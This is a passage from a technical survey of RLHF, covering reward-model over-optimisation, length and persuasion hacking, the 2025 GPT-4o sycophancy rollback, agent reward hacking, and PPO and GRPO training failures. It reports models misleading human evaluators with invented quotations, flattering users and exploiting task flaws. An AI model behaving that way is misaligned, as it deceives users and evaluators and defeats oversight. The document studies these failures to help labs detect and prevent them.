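$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

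Here $\pi$ is the optimised policy and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the starting one. The formula takes answers from the optimised policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they have become. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

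$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the distance at which true quality peaks:

$$d^{*}_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad d^{*}_{\text{RL}} = e^{\,\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}.$$

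Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$ sampling (both values are invented). Quality then peaks at a distance of 2.5 (6.25 nats), which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At twice that distance, the gain is zero. On the reinforcement-learning curve, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A team that trains past that point could therefore end up with a worse model than the SFT model it started from, even though the proxy score went up.

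Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less secure. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training.

Larger proxy reward models reduced $\beta$ smoothly, and more comparisons also improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many different comparisons did. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) wrongly cites the study for the opposite claim, that over-optimisation worsens with larger reward models and more data.

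Policy size made little difference to where the peak occurred, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reaching it at almost the same distance. This is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's decision to train a 175-billion-parameter policy with a much smaller reward model, but two sizes are weak evidence about a policy so much larger.

The researchers explain the curves with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the score is true quality plus random noise, choosing higher-scoring answers still raises quality, but more slowly than the score, because high scores are partly luck. Quality usually falls only when the reward model is systematically wrong about unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps.

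The study illustrates this effect with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the policy wrote ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. When it wrote 100, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. With 30,000 answers, the proxy scored one about a pothole highest, and the gold model also rated it above the sponge, at 0.55, so the gold model could be fooled too. The study measures how far a policy drifts from the scores of a single reward model, and people's judgments may differ from those of both models.

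*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supports the general pattern with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its scaling law also includes the amount of preference data, and its fits had an R² of 97% to 99%. Such a law could help a lab decide whether to buy more comparisons or stop training sooner.

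### Longer answers

Length is easy to exploit because people often prefer a fuller answer. The summarisation researchers tested their reward model on pairs made up of a summary and a labeler's improved edit of it. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's apparent success came from the length of its answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers from WebGPT, upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared SFT and PPO answers within each band, so any remaining gain in reward could not be due to length. They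 also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length after SFT (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| PPO's win rate against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

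The reward based on length did about as well as the learned reward models in all three settings. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may have been biased towards long answers, but such a bias cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary PPO, and still won nearly as often. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than the length-only policy but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy added more description instead.

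In the WebGPT data, human raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons. The reward model favoured length much more strongly, and among eight answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers found that the model had low confidence on most pairs and learned mainly from a small set of easy ones, in which raters tended to prefer the longer answer.

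These results should make a lab suspicious of a small PPO advantage over SFT, especially if the PPO model's answers are longer, but they do not show that all RLHF gains are illusory. The WebGPT reward model was weak, with an accuracy of 61.5%. In OpenAI's summarisation study, where the reward model was better and summaries had a length limit, people preferred the RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after controlling for length.

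### Answers that persuade people without being right

A wrong but convincing answer is harder to catch than a long one, because it can raise human ratings along with the reward model's score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing 7-billion-parameter models before and after PPO.

In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a "task-specific" reward model, based on people's judgments of such arguments, and separately with a "general" one, based on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Human evaluators then had three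 minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

| Setting | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly changed after PPO, but the model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the model improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

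The question-answering results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could not recognise a right answer, and a persuasive style was almost the only thing left to reward.

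Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward setting with full passages, a newer base model and prompts that asked it to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the hacking did not return, even though accuracy stayed close to chance. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have played some part.

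The critics reran only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators, so their critique weakens the original study without refuting all of it. The programming result holds up better, although the code cut off about a third of the prompts there too. The original study's lead author defended the missing passages by arguing that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either, and some real labeling is done that way. The study still supports a narrower warning that RLHF is likely to reward persuasion when neither the reward model nor the people behind it can check whether an answer is right.

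### GPT-4o's flattery

The best-documented case in a real product came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes in the update, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger,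 highlighted the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model looked good, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of users. No test before deployment measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the positive results from users. It completed the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

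This was reward hacking that A/B tests were poorly suited to catch. Both the tests and the new reward largely measured whether users liked an answer at the time, so more A/B testing would have reinforced the mistake. In response, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good.

The case does not show that every RLHF model will learn to flatter. Chandna and colleagues distinguish feedback from users, who may reward an answer that pleases them, from feedback from paid annotators, who follow instructions. InstructGPT relied on annotators. A lab that adds user feedback to the reward runs a greater risk of flattery.

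### Reward models in 2026

Recent reward models still have weak spots. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open ones, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one "hacked". On average, the models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model was mediocre in at least one category, and several did worse than chance on particular attacks. In a category called "hedge stripping", which evidently involves removing expressions of uncertainty, one 3-billion-parameter model picked the good answer only 21.4% of the time. If a policy were optimised against that model, training would push it strongly towards sounding more certain than it should, whereas InstructGPT hedged needlessly.

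The 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than some with 3 or 8 billion. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who changed the size of the reward model while holding its data fixed, because the open models come from different developers with different data. Size seems to help when everything else is equal, but a lab choosing among ready-made reward models should test them on the faults it cares about.

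### Remedies and their limits

The standard defence is the KL penalty, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it acted much like stopping training early. The gold score levelled off sooner, and at any distance from the starting model it was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, and one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments suggests that the penalty can do more. With the length-only reward on WebGPT, the policy won 56% of comparisons with a KL penalty and 53% without one. Tripling the penalty shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but they won only 45% of comparisons with answers from standard PPO. On the other two datasets, tripling it barely changed the length and also made the answers worse.

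Early stopping is even cheaper, provided the team knows when to stop. The reward model's score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has peaked, so the team needs an independent measure, which usually means paying people to rate the answers at several points in the run. These ratings would easily have caught the gymnastics template, but not GPT-4o's flattery if the raters had liked being flattered.

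Another option is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k).$$

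With $k$ rounds and a fixed total distance $d$, the extra gain is $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. Going from one round to four adds $1.39\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$, and doubling that gain takes 16 rounds. Each round needs more human labor, and the researchers expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. Fresh data also does not change the $\alpha$ term, so some of the policy's score still comes from favorable noise. If the labelers share a bias, the reward model will learn it again from the new comparisons.

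A lab can also train several separate reward models, called an ensemble, and lower the reward for answers on which they disagree. This is one way to apply the idea in *A Statistical Perspective* of penalising answers where the reward estimate is less trustworthy. The penalty should work best on errors that only one or two of the models make. Models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned to favour length, and they would then agree on a high reward for a long, empty answer.

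Correcting the data can work better, though not reliably. Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference pairs so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. On Stack Exchange questions, the resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change left the reward model 52.6% accurate, little better than guessing.

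All these remedies take skilled work, and most need people to check for problems the reward model cannot detect. A lab's budget for PPO should include that checking.

### Whether SFT avoids the problem

Training an SFT model only on demonstrations does not optimize it against a reward score. The model can copy the labelers' faults, such as wordiness or false claims, but it is not rewarded for finding new ways to please them. If the demonstrations never call anyone a "28yo dude", training does not push the model to do so. This is an advantage for a lab that cannot afford to keep checking its model against fresh human ratings.

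Filtering brings back a mild form of the problem. FeedME kept the model-written answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7, so answers that fooled the labelers could enter the training data. But the optimization pressure is limited. Suppose one answer in ten receives a 7. A model that learned to imitate those answers perfectly would have a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats, from the model that wrote them. The policy behind the gymnastics summary had a KL divergence of about 250. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than selection does for the same improvement, but the difference is large. Repeated rounds of filtering would add to the pressure, as would replacing human raters with a reward model.

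Training the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, does not prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these direct methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

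Models that act as agents and use tools can hack a task by exploiting a flaw in it instead of completing it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports substantially higher rates of this in models that had gone through reinforcement learning after pretraining. This fits the view that SFT carries less risk, but it is only an association, and the reinforcement learning may have used rewards other than human preferences. The rates also depended heavily on the tasks. Some models exploited flaws only in harder versions of the standard tasks. Simple changes to close loopholes cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without reducing task success.

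## How PPO works and how its training runs fail

Reward hacking can spoil a PPO run that works as designed. Optimisation collapse is a breakdown of the run itself, and it can happen even when the reward is a simple check on the answer to a maths problem. PPO is more prone to collapse than SFT because it trains on the policy's own answers, so a bad update leads to worse answers, which become the training data for the next update.

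### One training step

At the start of each step, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the training program records the probability the policy gave each token. The reward model then gives each finished answer one score, $r(x,y)$, which counts as a reward for the last token.

Every token also carries a KL penalty. The program looks up how probable the same token would have been under the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the starting model and $T$ the position of the last token, the reward for token $t$ is

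$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.02$, a token that is twice as likely under the policy as under the starting model incurs a penalty of 0.014 points, and a hundred such tokens incur 1.4 points. A token that is less likely under the policy receives a small bonus, but averaged over the policy's own answers, the total is always a penalty or zero.

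A score for the whole answer doesn't show which tokens earned it. PPO therefore uses a value network (also called a critic), which estimates at each point in the answer how much reward is still to come. Write $V_t$ for its estimate just before token $t$, with $V_{T+1} = 0$. The program compares successive estimates and combines them:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

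If the value network predicts 0.3 points before a token and 1.0 after it, then $\delta_t$ is 0.7, ignoring the penalty, and the token turned out better than predicted. The advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, estimates how much better the token was than the policy's usual choice at that point. The setting $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the estimate relies entirely on the value network's next prediction, to 1, where it uses the reward the answer actually received, which is right on average but noisy. Many teams use 0.95.

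Finally, the program updates the policy to increase the clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer. It starts at 1 and changes as the program makes several updates on the same batch. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1, the clip range $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and earlier updates have already made the token 1.5 times as likely. Without the clip, its term would be 1.5. The clip caps the term at 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't increase it, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. The other combinations of advantage and ratio work as follows.

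| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No further push |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Pushes it up |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No further push |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Pushes it down |

The clip removes a token's gradient once its probability has moved too far in the direction its advantage favours, but keeps the gradient when the probability has moved the wrong way. Updates from other tokens can still move this token's ratio past the limit of 1.2, because all tokens share the same parameters.

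The clip also resets with each batch. A token whose probability grew by 20% per batch would go from 1% to about 95% in 25 batches, and InstructGPT's run had 500. The KL penalty guards against this gradual drift because it always compares the policy with the initial model.

The program also adjusts the value network after each batch to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed.

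### Four networks at once

SFT uses one network, while PPO uses four: the policy, the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value network. InstructGPT's largest run used two networks of 175 billion parameters and two of 6 billion, for a total of 362 billion. OpenAI stored the weights at two bytes per parameter, so they took up about 724 gigabytes, compared with 350 for SFT. Gradients and optimiser state need additional memory in both cases.

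Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, faced the same burden at a much smaller scale. They set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, using open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. To train the largest model with PPO on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, they moved the starting model and the reward model from GPU memory to the machine's main memory.

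The program also has to alternate between generating text and computing gradients. These are different kinds of work, so teams now often use separate software for each, and this has become another cause of training collapse.

### What a team has to tune

Huang and colleagues published their settings in full, so it is possible to compare them with InstructGPT's.

| Setting | What it controls | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues |
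|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient ($\beta$) | Cost of moving away from the starting model | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Clip range ($\epsilon$) | How far one batch encourages a token to move | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Batch size | Answers sampled before each round of updates | 512 | 512 |
| Updates per batch | How often the policy changes before it writes new answers | 8 | 4 |
| Episodes | Answers sampled in the whole run | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
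| Sampling temperature | Variety in the sampled answers | 1 | 0.7 |
| Weight averaging | Smooths the weights over successive updates | Decay 0.992 | Not listed |
| Pretraining coefficient | Weight on ordinary next-token training | 27.8 | Not listed |

With a decay of 0.992, the newest weights make up 0.8% of the running average, so one bad update changes it little. The pretraining coefficient is used in PPO-ptx, the version that limits drops in benchmark scores. PPO-ptx added eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, which doubled the training time.

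Some of these settings have a narrow useful range. When Ouyang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, labelers rated the model's outputs poorly both with no penalty and with a coefficient of 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

PPO was even more sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The researchers tried rates from 2.55 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 2.55 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, on the two smaller models. Without the pretraining mix, every run above 8.05 × 10<sup>−6</sup> diverged, which made about half the range on that scale unusable. They trained SFT models of the same two sizes at 9.65 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, above the point where PPO failed, although rates aren't exactly comparable between the two losses.

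Clipping cannot prevent this kind of divergence. It removes a token's contribution to the gradient only after the probability ratio has left the permitted range, and a single large update can move the ratio far outside that range. PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate, so mixing in pretraining data seems to have improved stability as well as benchmark scores.

### Rising reward, stable loss and worse answers

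A run can also degenerate while its main metrics look normal. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with a plain version of PPO. The training loss converged and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated. This "pattern collapse" overlaps with reward hacking, and the reward model partly caused it.

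The researchers compared good and bad runs to find measures that would have revealed the problem. In collapsed runs, the answers grew longer, the KL divergence from the SFT model climbed, and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to the model that writes it, so a low value suggests that the policy is repeating a formula. Recording all three measures during training takes little compute and requires no human ratings.

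Zheng and colleagues then tested the known remedies one at a time. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation made little difference. Normalising and clipping them kept training stable for a while, but the warning signs rose as before, which suggested that collapse would come later. Only a penalty on KL divergence or a bonus for variety in the policy's outputs kept training stable for long. They preferred the KL penalty because the variety bonus was very sensitive to its settings and to how it was implemented.

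Anthropic had earlier used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and found that the penalty had no significant effect, whereas Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found it critical. The results may differ because of the models, the reward models or the length of the runs. Whatever the reason, a team cannot rely on a coefficient copied from a paper.

Another experiment started PPO from a model without SFT, and the model's command of language deteriorated badly. OpenAI sometimes skipped the supervised step, so a strong base model may not need it, but a 7-billion-parameter model seems to.

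### A value network that misleads the policy

Responses can also suddenly become short instead of growing out of control. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, saw this when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length about competition maths. Its responses shortened sharply as soon as PPO began, and its accuracy fell too. The reward came from a program that checked the final answer and did not favour short responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

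They traced the problem to a common shortcut, starting the value network from a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A reward model is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The copied value network therefore predicts a low reward at the beginning of an answer and a higher one as the answer goes on, so nearly every token seems to improve the result. If this drift raises the estimate by 0.01 per token and $\lambda$ is 0.95, a token early in a long answer gets about 0.2 points of undeserved advantage. Tokens near the end get less. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias towards early tokens led the policy to stop sooner.

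Long answers also weaken the signal that would correct the value network. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward shrinks by 5% for each token it passes back through. About 7% of it reaches the first token of a 53-token summary, and almost none reaches the first token of a 1,000-token answer.

To fix this, the team trains the value network before PPO starts, using answers from the unchanged SFT model, until its estimates are accurate. During PPO, the team uses $\lambda = 1$ to train the value network and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. With answers limited to 8,000 tokens, a model trained with ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Pretraining the value network raised this to 29.4%, and making both changes raised it to 41.9%. The number of pretraining steps needs tuning. In a separate comparison, 100 steps gave 30.1%, but 50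 gave 20.6% and 150 gave 25.1%.

Zheng and colleagues found that the value network's initialization hardly affected PPO's final performance, though pretraining the network made early training smoother. Answer length probably explains why the newer result differs. Chat replies in 2023 were short, and the demonstrations OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT averaged only about 43 tokens. A lab whose model writes long answers should give the newer result more weight.

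Even a well-initialised value network may perform poorly. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO's value networks can distinguish between answers but fail to track how the expected reward changes within a single answer. This is a serious weakness because the reason to have a value network is to judge individual tokens.

### Falling entropy

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A policy evenly split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats at that point. If it gives one of them 99%, the entropy is 0.06 nats. Entropy normally declines somewhat during training, since learning should concentrate probability on fewer tokens. But if the policy nearly always writes the same thing, PPO has no alternatives to compare, and the policy stops learning.

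Reinforcement learning tends to lower the policy's entropy. An answer that scores well becomes more likely, so the policy samples it more often and training reinforces it again. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents this in an agent trained to use search. The agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and it stopped exploring.

Low entropy alone doesn't prove that a run has failed. *Long-MDR* (2026) distinguishes a policy that has converged on good behaviour from one that has collapsed, meaning its entropy drops sharply while its reward is still below what it could reach. The distinction matters most for agents that take 75 or more tool-use turns, because one early choice can determine the course of the whole search. When the researchers detected a collapse, they returned to the last checkpoint before it and resumed training with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus.

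Using an entropy bonus from the start of training can also work. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared two bonus strengths in preliminary experiments on a reasoning model. The stronger bonus was better at preventing entropy collapse and gave better test results. Nearly all of this evidence comes from reasoning models and agents, so it is a weaker guide to how often entropy problems ruin RLHF on ordinary requests. Still, recording entropy takes almost no extra work.

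### Errors in the code

*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug in one of the earliest RLHF projects on language models. OpenAI's researchers were training GPT-2 to continue text with positive sentiment when a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while training rewarded it for low ratings. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that kind of text.

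The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They later suggested giving every labeler a way to halt training, like the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line. They also found that a bug in any component would break the whole system and that debugging one component separately was awkward.

Most errors are less dramatic. Huang and colleagues list 25 details of their summarisation work, and mistakes in several of them would cause trouble without an error message. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time. The ratio $\rho_t$ then differs from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. OpenAI used dropout for InstructGPT's SFT models, so a team that reuses its SFT settings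 for PPO can break training by leaving on dropout that was harmless during SFT.

Training can also fail because of the stop marker, which ends an answer. Answers in a batch differ in length, so programs pad the shorter ones. Many programs use the stop marker itself as padding and then leave all padding out of the loss, so the model never learns to produce the marker and often keeps writing. This is an SFT error, but PPO makes it more serious. Huang and colleagues' reward model gave a meaningful score only at the stop marker, so they gave every answer without one a score of −1, which also discouraged rambling.

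Some of their runs failed even with all these details right. Two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both earned more reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The summaries ran words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". A weak reward model probably contributed, since the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones.

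### Can careful tuning make PPO stable?

Defenders of PPO can argue that these failures come from careless or early work. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still describes the algorithm as simple and reliable in practice. Zheng and colleagues combined the remedies that had worked into a version called PPO-max, which normalises and clips rewards, applies a KL penalty, pretrains the value network and mixes in pretraining data. Training with it ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing, and people preferred the resulting models to the SFT models that training started from.

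Huang and colleagues' results also support the reply. They used the same learning rate for SFT, reward modelling and PPO at all three model sizes, without tuning it, and ran four random seeds. Apart from the failures at the smallest size, quality rose with model size, and GPT-3.5 chose their best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

PPO can be stable, and a team that starts today from published code has a much better chance of success than one that started in 2021. But both successes came after long experimentation, on models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Huang and colleagues' summaries were only about 50 tokens long. Zheng and colleagues warn that they aimed for stability more than for the best final model, and that stability doesn't guarantee a better model. They also found no score during training that reliably predicted the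 final model's quality, so a lab still has to evaluate finished models and expect to discard some.

### Removing the value network

Many developers have since dropped the value network, which is expensive to train. The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular for training reasoning models. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the average score of the group replaces the value network's estimate. If answer $i$ has the score $R_i$, every token in it receives the advantage

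$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The three invented "serendipity" scores of 2, 1 and −3 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so the advantages are 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. The update then uses the same clipped objective as PPO. A popular variant doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so biases training according to how difficult the question is.

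GRPO has no value network, so it avoids the initialisation problem that Yuan and colleagues found. At the 8,000-token limit it scored 35.8% on AIME, against 5.6% for ordinary PPO. The repaired PPO did better than either, and at 16,000 tokens it scored 48.8% to GRPO's 38.9%. A good value network can credit the step that solved the problem, while GRPO gives the same credit to every token in a successful answer, including the mistakes.

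GRPO remains vulnerable to falling entropy. If all the answers in a group are alike, their scores are too, so the advantages carry little information. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) identifies this as a reason GRPO training stagnates. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that entropy tends to collapse because of GRPO's objective, and that two later variants, DAPO and GSPO, preserve it better.

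*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of PPO and GRPO, covered more than 1,200 training runs and found no overall winner. PPO generally led when batches were small, and GRPO caught up or overtook it when they were large. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed still larger batches to catch up. Only 96 of the runs used language models, so the evidence comes mostly from simpler control tasks. The pattern fits the mathematics, since averaging over more answers reduces the same noise that a value network is meant to remove. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) likewise reports that methods with a value network learn more from each sample.

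For a lab choosing between SFT and RLHF in 2026, this means one fewer network to store and tune. RLHF still needs a reward, fresh samples, a clip range and someone to watch the run.

### When the sampling and training software disagree

To save time, developers now usually sample answers with one program built for fast generation and compute gradients with another. Both use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training program computes gradients as if the answers came from its own version of the policy, which biases the updates.

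Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced much of the problem to BF16, the number format most developers use for training. BF16 covers a huge range of values but stores each one coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, an older format of the same size, it is about 1.001. The rounding differences build up over a long answer, and the researchers measured a mismatch for whole answers that was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

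To test what this did to training, they collected 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should bring its accuracy on these close to 100%. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. With both sampling and training in FP16, runs stayed stable and reached about 99%, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. The gap between the two programs' probabilities grew before every collapse, so it can serve as an early warning. InstructGPT used FP16.

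Later work disputes that rounding fully explains the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as developing during training, as updates become noisier. It proposes lowering the learning rate when the average answer length surges, because it found such surges to be a reliable sign of approaching instability.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can make the training and inference programs choose different sub-networks, and the probabilities they compute may then differ greatly. The researchers found that rounding alone explained the ordinary small differences, while these routing disagreements greatly amplified the extreme ones.

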